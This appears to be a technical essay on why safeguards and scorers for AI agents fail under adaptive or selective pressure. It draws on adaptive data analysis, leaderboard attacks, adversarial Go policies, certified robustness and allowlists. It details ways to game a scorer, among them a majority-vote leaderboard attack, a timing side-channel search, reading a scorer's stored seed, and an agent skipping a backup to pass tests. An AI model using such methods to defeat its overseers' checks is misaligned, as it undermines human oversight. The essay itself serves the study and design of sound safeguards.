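With $n = 10{,}000$ records and $k = 1{,}000$ questions, all the answers are within 0.023 of the truth with probability 95 per cent. Ignoring constants, the error is $\sqrt{\log k/n}$, which is 0.026 here and hardly grows with $k$.

If each question may depend on the earlier answers, the inequality no longer applies. The error can reach the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$, which is 0.32 for the same figures. An answer on a scale from 0 to 1 that may be wrong by that much is close to useless. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) reports that, for accuracy $\alpha$, about $\log k/\alpha^2$ records are enough when the questions are fixed, and about $k/\alpha^2$ when they are adaptive and the answers are computed directly from the sample.

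*Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2024) points out that adaptive questioning can do its damage in only two rounds, a batch of questions chosen in advance and then one more question built from all the answers. In the paper's example, an analysis first measures how strongly each of 400 attributes correlates with a label, then asks how well a classifier built from those 400 results performs. The paper adds that with unlimited numerical precision, two questions could be enough for an unbounded error, because the first answer could encode the entire data set. An error message that prints the failing test case comes close to that.

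If the number of rounds $r$ is small and known, some mechanisms have an error of about $r\sqrt{\log k/n}$. One simple method is to split the sample and use a fresh part for each round. In the example, two rounds give an error of 0.053. A deployer can limit the number of rounds by withholding scores until the end of the day, so that fifty drafts submitted in one day count as a single round.

### A leaderboard that anyone can climb

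Machine learning competitions are the best-known worked example. On Kaggle, a platform for these competitions, participants get inputs without labels, submit predicted labels, and see a score that the host computes on a hidden portion of the true labels. A public leaderboard ranks teams by their best score, but the host determines the final result using labels held back from this scoring. Blum and Hardt (2015) asked in *The Ladder* how far a participant could raise the public score using only the scores.

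The attack requires no knowledge of the subject. Suppose there are 10,000 hidden labels, each 0 or 1. The participant submits 1,000 random lists, keeps those that score above 50 per cent, and submits a final list in which each label is the majority vote of the kept lists.

The random lists score 50 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, so those above 50 score about 50.4 on average. Each kept list is thus a very slightly informed guess about every hidden label. A single guess of this kind is worth almost nothing, but about 500 independent ones add up, and the majority is right on about 57 per cent of the hidden labels. While $k$ is small beside $n$, the vote's score is roughly

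$$\frac12+0.225\sqrt{\frac kn},$$

which agrees with the rate that *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) attributes to Blum and Hardt. On labels outside the hidden set, the vote is still right half the time.

Without the final vote, the best of the 1,000 random lists would score only about 51.6 per cent. If the safeguard approves any classifier that scores at least 55 per cent, a random list passes with a probability of about $10^{-23}$, while the vote passes almost every time. Combining one's best attempts is good practice in machine learning, and an agent maximizing a score could easily arrive at it without intending to defeat the test.

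Blum and Hardt's remedy, called the Ladder, publishes a new score only if a submission beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. In their experiments the vote gained only a small bias against the Ladder, while the Kaggle-style leaderboard rapidly lost accuracy as submissions increased. The proof relies on counting the possible histories of feedback. With a margin of 0.1, the best score can improve only about ten times, so about 180 bits can record everything a participant learns from 1,000 submissions. A thousand exact scores can take more than 13,000 bits, which is more than the hidden labels contain. The resulting error is on the order of $(\log k/n)^{1/3}$, or about 0.09 in the example, and it rises only to about 0.11 after a million submissions.

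The guarantee covers only the score of the best submission so far and leaves the rest without an accurate score. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that an error of 0.01 also takes a million hidden labels, too many for most competitions. The same paper points out that a participant who opens a new account for every submission has no previous best, and so gets a fresh score each time. The same problem arises when a deployer runs many copies of an agent, each with its own budget and all writing to the same notes, so $k$ should be the total over all the copies. Blum and Hardt offer a variant that tracks the ranks on the leaderboard instead of the teams, so it doesn't depend on who holds which account.

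### How noise restores validity

*Climbing a shaky ladder* reports that the vote attack can be very effective even against the standard Ladder, but that adding a little random noise to the scores mostly neutralizes it. The noise had a standard deviation of $3/\sqrt n$, or three percentage points with 10,000 labels.

It may seem odd that making every answer slightly wrong should make the answers more trustworthy. The explanation comes from differential privacy, a standard that computer scientists developed to protect the people in a database. A randomized procedure meets it if changing any one record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor $e^{\tau}$, plus a tiny amount $\beta$. Let $f$ be the yes-or-no question that an analyst ends up asking after a series of private answers about the records $x_1,\dots,x_n$. Now imagine replacing $x_i$ with a fresh record from the population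 before the series begins, and call the question that results $f'$. Privacy gives the inequality, and the equality holds because $f'$ has had no contact with $x_i$:

$$\mathbb E[f(x_i)]\ \le\ e^{\tau}\,\mathbb E[f'(x_i)]+\beta\ =\ e^{\tau}\,\mathbb E[f(\mathcal D)]+\beta .$$

Relative to $f'$, the old record is a random member of the population. With $\tau=0.05$ and negligible $\beta$, if half the population has a property, then on average at most 52.6 per cent of the sample has it, however the analyst found that property. Bassily and colleagues extend this bound on the average to one that holds with high probability for all $k$ questions at once. They summarize the result as "stable algorithms cannot be wrong without realizing it", meaning that if the noisy answers are close to the sample values, they are also close to the population values.

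Keeping $k$ answers private to within $\tau$ takes noise of about $\sqrt k/(n\tau)$, and the standard argument needs $\tau$ to be about as small as the acceptable error $\alpha$ (Gribelyuk et al.). Setting both $\tau$ and the noise equal to $\alpha$ gives $\alpha^2\approx\sqrt k/n$, so the error is about $k^{1/4}/\sqrt n$, or 0.056 in the example.

For a decade that was the best known rate for adaptive questions with no limit on domain size, and Bassily and colleagues showed that their kind of stability could not improve on it. The mechanism of Gribelyuk and colleagues needs fewer records, about $\sqrt k/\alpha+1/\alpha^2$ up to logarithmic factors, which nearly matches the known lower bound.

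| Questions and answers | Error, without constants or (last row) logarithms | 10,000 records, 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance; sample fractions | $\sqrt{\log k/n}$ | 0.026 |
| Adaptive; sample fractions | $\sqrt{k/n}$ | 0.32 |
| Adaptive; Gaussian noise | $k^{1/4}/\sqrt n$ | 0.056 |
| Adaptive; mechanism of Gribelyuk and colleagues | $\sqrt k/n+1/\sqrt n$ | 0.013 |

If the deployer accepts an error of 0.1, the 10,000 records support about 100 adaptive questions with raw scores, 10,000 with Gaussian noise and a million with the new mechanism. These figures leave out constants, and the last figure also leaves out logarithmic factors that could be large in practice, so they are a better guide to how budgets scale than to the exact limit to set in a scorer.

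Noise also hinders the honest agent. With an error of 0.056, an improvement from 80 to 82 per cent is too small to detect, so the agent may discard its better draft. The deployer can restore the resolution by using more tests.

These results all concern errors of a percentage point or so in an average, which is a more serious limitation for the running example. Measuring a rate to within one in a million this way takes on the order of $10^{12}$ records, even for a single question. No amount of noise can fix a test suite that never checks whether the backup ran, because the faster job without the backup would also get full marks on fresh tests. The theory keeps the score on the sample close to the score in the population, but it doesn't address whether the score is a good proxy for what the deployer wants.

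### What an adversary with limited compute can do

Limits on computing power matter a great deal in adaptive data analysis, but the best-known barrier holds even for computationally efficient adversaries. Two earlier papers, by Hardt and Ullman and by Steinke and Ullman, showed that an efficient adversary can make any efficient mechanism fail after about $n^2$ questions, under the standard assumption that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert) exist.

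Their adversary chooses the population and fills it with secret encryption keys, then asks its questions in encrypted form. The mechanism has keys only for the records in its own sample, so it can read a question only at those records. Its answers have to depend on the sample, and over about $n^2$ questions they reveal it. This adversary bears little resemblance to a person analysing data or an agent shortening a maintenance job. Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia (2023), in *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model*, therefore split the adversary into two parts that cannot communicate. One part chooses the population and draws the sample, and the other asks the questions, knowing no more about the population than the mechanism does.

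The barrier stays at about $n^2$, but under a stronger assumption, that public-key cryptography exists, in which anyone can encrypt a message and only the holder of a secret key can read it. Nissim and colleagues also prove that any efficient balanced adversary with the structure of the known attacks would yield a form of public-key cryptography. The balanced version suits an agent that works against tests somebody else wrote, while an agent that writes its own tests, or generates the data for them, is closer to the original version.

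With 10,000 hidden tests, $n^2$ is 100 million, and the agent in the running example would need about 2,700 years at 100 attempts a day. With 100 hidden tests, $n^2$ is 10,000, which an automated loop might get through in a night. Neither figure is exact, because the results are asymptotic. The results show that certain guarantees are impossible, not that a score-seeking agent will start encrypting its submissions.

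*Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the adversary's computing power matters below $n^2$ questions when the mechanism answering them is deterministic. The earlier argument that adaptivity gains nothing against deterministic safeguards doesn't apply here, because the mechanism's sample of $n$ records is secret. If the analyst's computing power is limited and pseudorandom generators exist, a deterministic mechanism can handle about $n^2$ questions. It extracts a few random bits from the sample, stretches them into a long sequence that no efficient analyst can tell from true randomness, and uses that sequence as noise. An analyst with unlimited computing power can make the mechanism fail after about $n\log n$ questions. For 10,000 records, that is roughly 130,000 questions, compared with 100 million when the analyst's computing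 power is limited.

The simplest attack by an analyst with unlimited compute works by elimination. The analyst lists every data set the mechanism could be holding, works out how the mechanism would answer for each, and looks for a question to which any acceptable answer will rule out a constant fraction of the list. After enough such questions only the true data set remains, and the analyst asks a question that fits those records and hardly any others. With only 100 records from 2,000 possible ones, the list begins with about $10^{330}$ data sets, so no real agent will do this. Against an agent with finite compute, a scorer can therefore use pseudorandom noise without reducing the query budget. If the agent can read the stored seed, the guarantee no longer holds, and only a white-box model would describe that case.

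Cohen and colleagues also show that $b$ secret random bits add at most about $b$ to the number of questions an unlimited analyst needs. Withstanding $n^2$ questions from such an analyst therefore takes about $n^2$ random bits.

### Analysts who forget

The standard objection to these pessimistic bounds is that real analysts aren't adversaries. *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Zrnic and Hardt, 2019) calls this the "knee jerk reaction", but it has some merit. When Blum and Hardt examined the submission files of a real Kaggle competition, they found little overfitting, and the errors in the public scores were generally no larger than chance would produce. The participants had scores, retries and prize money, but they did not climb the leaderboard by majority vote.

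But "not adversarial" is no use in a proof until somebody says what it means. Zrnic and Hardt do so by limiting the analyst's memory. Their analyst carries a state $h_t$, updates it with each answer and chooses the next question from the state alone:

$$h_t=\psi_t(h_{t-1},a_{t-1}),\qquad f_t=\phi_t(h_t).$$

If the state never changes, the questions are fixed in advance, and if it can record everything, the analyst is fully adaptive. A "progressive" analyst lies in between. It has a recency bias, which means that for some $\lambda<1$,

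$$\|\psi_t(h,a)-\psi_t(h',a)\|\le\lambda\,\|h-h'\| .$$

Whatever difference an old answer made to the state shrinks by the factor $\lambda$ at every step. Two further conditions are that a small change in an answer makes at most a proportionate change in the state, and that the state takes discrete values, so that two states that are close enough are identical. There is then an efficient way of answering $t$ questions with an error of about

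$$\sqrt{\frac{K(\lambda)\,d\,\log t}{n}},\qquad K(\lambda)\approx\frac{\log\big(1/(1-\lambda)\big)}{\log(1/\lambda)},$$

where $d$ is the number of figures in each answer. The proof replaces the analyst with a truncated copy that has seen only the last few answers. The copy has few rounds of adaptivity, and because the real analyst has nearly forgotten everything older, the two ask almost the same questions.

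For 10,000 records, 1,000 questions and one number per answer, $\lambda=0.5$ gives an error bound of 0.026, the same as for questions fixed in advance. The bound rises to 0.12 at $\lambda=0.9$, and above roughly 0.97 it is no better than the 0.32 for an analyst with perfect memory and raw scores. These thresholds are rough because the bounds omit constants, but they show that the benefit shrinks quickly as $\lambda$ grows. Plain Gaussian noise gives a bound of 0.056 for every possible analyst, which is better once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.75. The result matters more for very large budgets. After 100 million questions the worst-case bounds are too loose to be useful, while the bound for an analyst with $\lambda=0.5$ is still about 0.04.

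Zrnic and Hardt also treat "conservative" analysts, who give each new answer less weight than the one before. For a fixed rate of decline, the bound for these analysts is of order $(\log t)^{1/4}/\sqrt n$. Several standard procedures satisfy one definition or the other, including gradient descent in various settings, some recurrent neural networks, and value iteration, a planning method in which a discount factor below 1 serves as $\lambda$. This may explain why gradient descent overfits less than its adaptivity would suggest.

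An AI agent meets the discreteness condition because a computer stores its memory in finitely many bits. The proportionality condition is harder to meet, because an agent that keeps a draft if the score beats a cutoff and deletes it otherwise makes a large change to its memory in response to a tiny difference in score. Coarsely rounding the scores would help. The forgetting condition is the hardest to meet. An agent that keeps a full log of its attempts and results matches Zrnic and Hardt's example for $\lambda=1$, an analyst who writes each answer into a new slot of memory and is therefore fully adaptive.

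Deleting the log would not be enough, because the current draft also retains information from past scores. In the leaderboard attack, the participant needs only a running tally of votes for each label, not a record of the 1,000 scores, and the tally counts every kept list in full. If the tally faded by a tenth with each submission, only the last ten or so kept lists would carry much weight, and the final vote would score about 51 per cent instead of 57. Similarly, if an agent revises a program over 200 rounds and keeps whichever version scores better each time, the program's text reflects the results of all 200 comparisons.

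To rely on the progressive bound, a deployer would have to make both the log and the draft fade, for instance by making the agent rewrite its program from the original instructions every few attempts. That would lose much of the benefit of letting it retry. The deployer would also need to justify a particular value of $\lambda$. Watching the agent behave well for a month isn't enough, because the condition covers every pair of states the agent's memory could be in, including pairs that didn't occur that month.

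## The view that only a white-box worst-case guarantee will do

The progressive bound depends on an assumption about what the agent forgets, and the other guarantees also depend on assumptions. A frequency estimate holds only if the distribution of proposals is known, and a black-box guarantee holds only if the agent sees nothing but responses. The most demanding view is that a safeguard must hold against every white-box adversary, without any of these assumptions.

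### A kilobyte of input

Yudkowsky argues for this standard in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue between a philanthropist and a computer security expert, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the alignment research group he co-founded. The expert imagines a system that takes in one kilobyte per session, which allows $2^{8000}$, or about $10^{2400}$, possible inputs. If a googol of them, $10^{100}$, make the system misbehave, a random input is bad with probability $10^{-2300}$. A computer that had tried a billion inputs a second since the beginning of the universe would have made about $4\times10^{26}$ attempts, and its chance of having found even one bad input would be below $10^{-2270}$.

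The expert argues that an intelligent adversary who understands the system may find one of the bad inputs anyway. When the philanthropist concludes that the problem is facing a clever opponent, the expert corrects her: "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part."

The dialogue doesn't explain how a search would succeed, but the 20-character approval code suggests a way. Suppose the bad inputs are those that begin with a particular 958 bytes, which makes them about as rare as the expert's. Suppose also that the system takes measurably longer the more of these bytes are right. A search can then find the bytes one at a time, in at most $256\times958\approx245{,}000$ attempts, which would take about a quarter of a millisecond.

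The kilobyte example shows that the rarity of failures does not protect a safeguard once the agent can observe something correlated with them. This is a reason to cover adaptive strategies, but it does not yet show that the safeguard has to withstand an adversary who can read its code.

That further step comes from the dialogue's account of passwords. An "ordinary paranoid" programmer hides the password file, then encrypts it and hides the key somewhere else. The expert would store only a one-way hash of each password, which nobody can feasibly reverse, so the system stays secure even if somebody reads the disk. The safety argument then no longer assumes that the disk's contents stay secret. A black-box guarantee for a safeguard often depends on keeping a test suite or a stored seed hidden, and the deployer needs a white-box guarantee to stop relying on that secrecy.

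Adding more secrets is a poor substitute, because someone who has read one hidden key has probably found a way to read the others. Stacked safeguards have the same weakness. Two checkers that each miss one harmful action in 10,000 would together miss one in 100 million if their misses were independent, but still one in 10,000 if they miss the same actions.

### Learners and false assumptions

Many people find the claim that optimization produces strange results too vague to be persuasive. A later essay, *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial*, tries to make it more precise. It starts from the premise that a safety assumption is dangerous only if it is false, because nobody can break a true one. People who train a strong learner make assumptions about its data, its learning process and what it will end up learning. If one of these is false, a learner more capable than its makers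 may discover that, or learn facts that follow from its being false. The makers would then be safer with a weaker learner. The essay treats this as adversarial because the makers want the system to behave as if their assumptions were true, while training pushes it towards what is true.

Neither of the essay's main examples involves an enemy. In one, the biologist Michael Wade repeatedly selected insect populations for low numbers of adults. Some populations became more cannibalistic, while others developed more slowly or became less fertile. In the other, players of a tabletop game discover that its home-made alchemy rules let them turn bread, garlic and a healing potion into enormous explosions, which ruins the battles the game master had planned. The essay also describes a hypothetical case in which trainers reward a programming system for performance and penalize the security holes they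 can find. A program with a hole they can't find then earns the highest reward.

A commenter objected that some false assumptions do harm whether or not the system discovers them. A nuclear reactor or an aircraft's control system can fail because of a design error without understanding anything. An intelligent system might also know that an assumption will break down in future and do nothing about it. The author replied that the key assumptions are about the learner itself, such as that training on short-sighted text prediction won't produce long-term planning.

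The reply narrows the claim considerably. The firm that deploys the maintenance agent also makes assumptions about the world, for instance that an old backup is still readable. If that assumption is false, the first job that skips the backup does damage regardless of what the agent has learned, so the risk depends on how often such jobs occur. The objection weakens the reason for expecting the agent to find the gaps, but it doesn't undermine the worst-case guarantee, which covers both actions that exploit a gap and actions that hit it by accident. The essay is also about superintelligence. It cites encryption as a case where attackers have all the information they need but not enough computing power, and an agent with limited compute may be in the same position with many flaws.

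Pope's objection that training contains no opponent doesn't settle the matter, because neither argument assumes one. A commenter on *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, an essay that favours the security approach, gave a stronger reply: until someone has built a powerful adversarial optimizer, nothing is working against the detector meant to catch one. A random failure could let such an optimizer arise, and that would be hard to correct, so developers need very low failure rates "in the absence of adversarial optimization". For the maintenance agent, this would mean a much smaller $\varepsilon$ and no adversary, which is enough only if the failure rate stays low under selection for score.

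### A guarantee that outlasts the agent

Another argument for this view is practical and needs no theory of how optimizers find flaws. A white-box worst-case guarantee covers all strategies, so it doesn't depend on the agent's abilities or access. When the firm installs a more capable version, the estimate of one failure in a million no longer applies, because it described the old version's proposals. A black-box guarantee no longer applies once the agent can read the directory where the scorer keeps its seed. The white-box guarantee holds after both changes. The dialogue applies the same principle to an AI system that might improve very fast overnight. Its designers should build it to stop after a set amount of improvement and wait for an operator, so that they don't have to guess the speed.

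Users can gain access to a system's internal state without malicious intent. Ajtai and colleagues describe a central server that gathers statistics from remote users and sends them parts of its internal state to reduce communication. The users' later data may then depend on that state, although nobody wants the server to fail. Ajtai and colleagues also mention shared online repositories, where all users may be able to see the data structures that track versions. A coding agent working in the same repository as its test suite is in a similar position.

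The guarantee may still depend on the query budget $q$ and the time bound $T$. One of Ajtai and colleagues' algorithms, which finds every occurrence of a pattern in a text, needs memory proportional to $\log T$, so allowing for $2^{160}$ steps instead of $2^{80}$ only doubles the memory.

### The price in the running example

In the running example, a single approved harmful action voids the white-box guarantee for a fixed set of rules, just as it voids the oblivious one. The guarantee would still fail if $P(F)$ were $10^{-30}$ and the agent would need about $10^{25}$ years of ordinary work to come across the failure. A deployer who accepts nothing less than this guarantee therefore has no reason to reduce $P(F)$ from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-30}$.

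Testing cannot establish that $F$ is empty, because clean tests don't rule out failures among the untested actions. Establishing it requires a proof, and a proof needs an exact definition of $H$. "The job deleted a file it did not create" can be defined exactly, but "the job did no harm" probably can't.

If the safeguard draws fresh randomness for every action, it is easier to calculate how much stricter a worst-case guarantee has to be. Let $m$ be the probability that the safeguard misses a harmful action, and suppose, as before, that one ordinary proposal in a hundred is harmful. A yearly risk of 1 per cent then allows $m$ to be about $2.75\times10^{-5}$. A worst-case strategy makes all 36,500 of the year's attempts harmful, so $m$ can be only about $2.75\times10^{-7}$. Assuming nothing about how often the agent tries something harmful therefore requires a miss probability a hundred times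 lower.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

Some of the clearest evidence of how close learned systems come to this standard is from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) set out to defeat KataGo, a program that learns by playing against itself and was then the strongest publicly available Go program. They expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, because it was far stronger than any human and because training for strength in a two-player game is already training against an opponent.

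Researchers froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, in games against it. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player. When it looked ahead, it ran KataGo's network to predict the replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. The researchers call this gray-box access, which lies between the black-box and white-box models.

Their first adversary used 0.13 per cent of KataGo's training compute and won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game with the adversary ahead on points. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the outcome. With this rule, KataGo was about as strong as before and won all 1,000 games against the adversary.

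Training a fresh adversary against the defended version took about 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute, or roughly 2,200 days on one graphics processor. This adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. At ten million steps per move, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games. It won by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until a move before the capture. The adversary was not a strong player, since human amateurs could beat it.

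The adversary's goal was to win games, so it resembled a score-seeking agent more than the word "adversary" suggests. But it had access to more than task feedback, and it played a long series of games against an opponent that never changed. That access may matter less than expected, since a Go expert on the team learned the method from the game records and, without help from a computer, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The adversary itself did poorly against other superhuman programs, winning 6.1 per cent of games against one and 3.5 per cent against another.

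KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, training a new adversary against each.

| Defence | Result against a newly trained adversary | Attack compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions | Loses up to 92 per cent of games | 8 per cent of what the defence used |
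| Nine alternating rounds of attack and defence | Loses 81 per cent at 512 search steps, 4 per cent at 4,096 | Under 5 per cent of the defended program's |
| A different network type, the vision transformer | Loses 78 per cent at 65,536 search steps | Not compared here |

The second defence gave partial protection, as the fall from 81 to 4 per cent shows. But the last adversary from the nine rounds, which had 26 per cent of the defended program's compute, still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 steps. Nearly all the successful attacks were variations on the ring that a human player would handle easily.

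Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute compared with finding the attack. The defences worked against attacks chosen in advance but failed against attacks that adapted to them. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* gives the example of prison guards who start watching office block 17, after which the prisoners dig their tunnel from block 18. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make the defences work against adaptive attacks too. In their nine rounds, producing the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training against them.

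The Go results count against the hope that a learned grader will become reliable in the worst case simply by becoming very good on average, although a Go program is not a safeguard and losing a game is different from approving a harmful action. A gap between average and worst-case performance can also appear without an attacker. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) reports that programs trained in a similar way play Connect Four and Chomp strongly but keep departing from perfect play, which is known exactly for these small games.

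*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that when a learned grader supplies the training signal, training partly rewards exploiting the grader, so the "adversary" may be gradient descent itself. FAR.AI estimated a 20 per cent chance that anyone would solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI.

### Classifiers with certificates

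Some learned systems do come with proofs. Most of this work concerns image classifiers, which can change their answer after alterations too small for a person to notice. Such alterations are rare by chance but cheap to compute. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, call the computation an attack for convenience and add that "nothing in what follows requires intent". They define a classifier $f$ as $\varepsilon$-robust at an input $x$ if

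$$\forall x':\quad \|x-x'\|\le\varepsilon\ \Rightarrow\ f(x')=f(x).$$

Deciding this exactly is NP-complete for a common type of neural network, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Brau and colleagues conclude that exact checking is infeasible in real time for networks of interesting size.

One way round the problem is to build the network so that its sensitivity is known. Its Lipschitz constant $L$ is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in the input. If the winning category's score leads the runner-up's by $s$, and distance is the ordinary Euclidean kind, the answer cannot change within a radius of

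$$\frac{s}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

With $L=1$ and a lead of 0.5, the radius is about 0.35. A network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so designers usually limit each layer's constant to 1. Computing the certificate then takes one run of the network.

Randomized smoothing, the main alternative, adds random noise to the input many times and takes a majority vote of the classifier's predictions. A clearer majority gives a larger certified radius. The method works with any classifier, but it is slow and its certificate holds only with a chosen probability. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names the two approaches as the current leaders for Euclidean distance.

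Researchers measure progress by certified robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and whose labels provably don't change under any perturbation within a given radius. Until recently, most Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million parameters and did badly on ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained Lipschitz networks with one to two billion parameters and raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8 percentage points at radius 1.

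A radius of 1 is small. A change of that size, spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, alters every value by about 0.0026 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than one step on the usual scale of 255. Certified accuracy falls quickly as the radius grows. Among the earlier smoothing methods listed in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), the best on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten categories, certified 69.8 per cent of pictures at radius 0.5 and 29.2 per cent at radius 3. These radii measure the sum of the absolute changes, not Euclidean distance. The paper reports better certified accuracy than standard smoothing with nearly a tenth of the computation.

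Certificates like these transfer badly to a grader of an agent's actions. Hu and colleagues note that attention, the central mechanism in today's language models, has no straightforward Lipschitz bound, and their own network does not use attention. An agent's actions also need not stay within a small distance of any reference point.

A more basic difficulty is that a certificate guarantees that an answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. The maintenance script with the backup may differ by one line from the script without it. If the script without the backup lies within the certified radius of the one with it, a safeguard that approves the safe script will provably approve the unsafe one. A certificate around an approved action can therefore guarantee a failure. Certificates around refusals would be more useful, since they would show that no small rewording gets a blocked action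 through.

### Streams without secrets

Streaming theory does have white-box guarantees, with known trade-offs. The noise that protects hidden samples from a black-box adversary doesn't help against a white-box one because, as Ajtai and colleagues point out, differential privacy works by hiding internal information. They also show why withstanding a white-box adversary with unlimited computing power takes so much memory.

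Suppose Alice and Bob each hold a string of $n$ bits, and Bob must decide whether the strings are equal after receiving one message from Alice. If they can toss coins and make occasional errors, a message of about $\log n$ bits is enough. Without coins, it needs about $n$ bits. For strings of a billion bits, that is roughly 30 bits compared with a billion.

Suppose some streaming algorithm solved this problem with little memory against a white-box adversary. Alice runs it on her string and sends Bob its internal state. The algorithm must work even if the adversary picks Bob's string after seeing the state, so some outcome of Alice's coin tosses must work for every string Bob might hold. Alice finds that outcome by trying them all. Bob runs the rest of the algorithm with every possible outcome of his own coin tosses and takes the majority answer. This protocol uses no randomness, so the message,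 and with it the algorithm's memory, must be about $n$ bits long. With a variant of this argument, Ajtai and colleagues proved that counting distinct items and computing several other standard estimates require linear memory.

Some other tasks need much less memory to meet this guarantee. A Morris counter keeps an approximate count by raising its stored value with a probability that falls as the value grows. It remains accurate in the white-box game because it uses fresh randomness at each step. It needs about 5 bits, ignoring constants, to count to a billion, while any deterministic method needs about 30. If the adversary's computing power is limited, cryptography saves far more memory. To find all the points in a network that have identical neighbours, a deterministic algorithm needs memory of the order of $n^2/\log n$, while one that relies on a cryptographic hash needs about $n\log n$,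 which is about 2,500 times less for a million points.

However, accuracy can suffer. When items can be deleted as well as added, Ajtai and colleagues' method for counting distinct items could at best reduce the memory for a billion possible items to the order of 30,000, and the estimate might then be wrong by a similar factor. *Fast White-Box Adversarial Streaming Without a Random Oracle* (2024) gives faster algorithms that do not rely on an idealized public random function, which an algorithm could consult without storing.

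The successful algorithms use fresh randomness, rely on a computation that the adversary cannot finish, or are correct on every input. A learned grader with fixed weights uses no fresh randomness and is not protected by a hard computation, so it would have to be correct on every input.

### Lists of permitted actions

Defenders of the worst-case view can reply that a safeguard need not be learned. Let $W$ be a list of permitted actions, and let the safeguard approve an action only if it is on the list. Then

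$$F=H\cap W .$$

If $W$ contains 40 commands, two reviewers can check them in an afternoon and remove the harmful ones. If the reviewers make no mistakes, $F$ is then empty, and the agent can read the list as often as it likes. The dialogue recommends such lists over lists of forbidden actions, because a forbidden list protects a system only if its author thought of every harmful action. The rule about passing in Go shows that a simple rule can stop an attack completely while barely weakening play, though it did not stop the ring attack.

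Recent work on agents partly supports the reply. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads. The defences that held up best restrict where each argument of an agent's action may come from, rather than trying to recognize malicious text. A detector is weaker because the attacker can always adapt to it.

Short lists quickly become long, however. A command with a free argument, such as a file name, is a large family of actions, and a command that runs any program the agent has written allows nearly everything. Sequences are harder still to review. There are about $10^{16}$ ten-step sequences of 40 commands, and a reviewer who has approved each command separately has not looked at any of these sequences. Deleting last week's backup may be harmless, and so may postponing tonight's, but a job that does both leaves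 the firm with no backup.

A list of permitted actions also can't prevent omissions, such as the agent's shortcut of skipping the backup in the running example. The deployer needs a different kind of rule, such as counting the job as finished only if a new backup file exists and its contents match the data. A short program can check this, and the check can be correct for every possible job, but it guarantees only the backup, not the rest of the job.

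## The view that the guarantee should depend on how strongly the agent selects

An agent that writes fifty drafts of the maintenance job and submits the fastest takes a greater risk than one that submits its first draft, but it can still submit only something it has drafted. The frequency estimate ignores the choice among drafts, while the white-box guarantee allows for any choice. An intermediate view is that a guarantee should hold up to a stated amount of selection. The deployer measures how often ordinary proposals fail, limits how far selection can move the agent away from them, and calculates the highest failure rate consistent with that measurement and limit.

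A selection cap $\kappa$ is a ceiling on $w(a)=Q(a)/P(a)$, the factor by which selection makes an action likelier, for every action at once:

$$Q(a)\le\kappa\,P(a)\quad\text{for all }a\in A .$$

Adding up this inequality over the actions in $F$ gives the guarantee:

$$Q(F)\le\kappa\,P(F).$$

If $\kappa=1$, $Q$ must equal $P$, because both sum to one, and the bound reduces to the earlier frequency estimate. Without a cap, the agent can put all its probability on a single action in $F$, which is the worst case again.

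### The best of n drafts

Suppose the agent draws $n$ drafts independently from $P$ and submits the one with the highest score. An action can win only if it is among the drafts, so

$$Q(a)\le 1-(1-P(a))^n\le n\,P(a).$$

Taking the best of $n$ drafts therefore multiplies an action's probability by at most $n$. The same limit applies to the whole failure set $F$, since the submission can be in $F$ only if at least one draft is. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) uses the exact ratio, $(1-(1-p)^n)/p$, in its own bound, where $p$ is the action's original probability. With 100 drafts, the ratio is 99.995 for an action with $p=10^{-6}$. For an action that the agent proposes one time in five, the ratio can't exceed 5 for any number of drafts. Selection can thus multiply the probability of rare actions by far more than that of common ones.

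In the running example, best-of-100 raises the bound on the failure rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$ per action. The yearly bound becomes

$$1-(1-10^{-4})^{36{,}500}\approx0.974,$$

or about 97 per cent, compared with 3.6 per cent without selection. The agent reaches this bound only if drafts in $F$ always outscore the others. A deployer who wants to guarantee a yearly risk of 1 per cent under best-of-100 needs $P(F)$ to be at most $2.75\times10^{-9}$, or one in 364 million.

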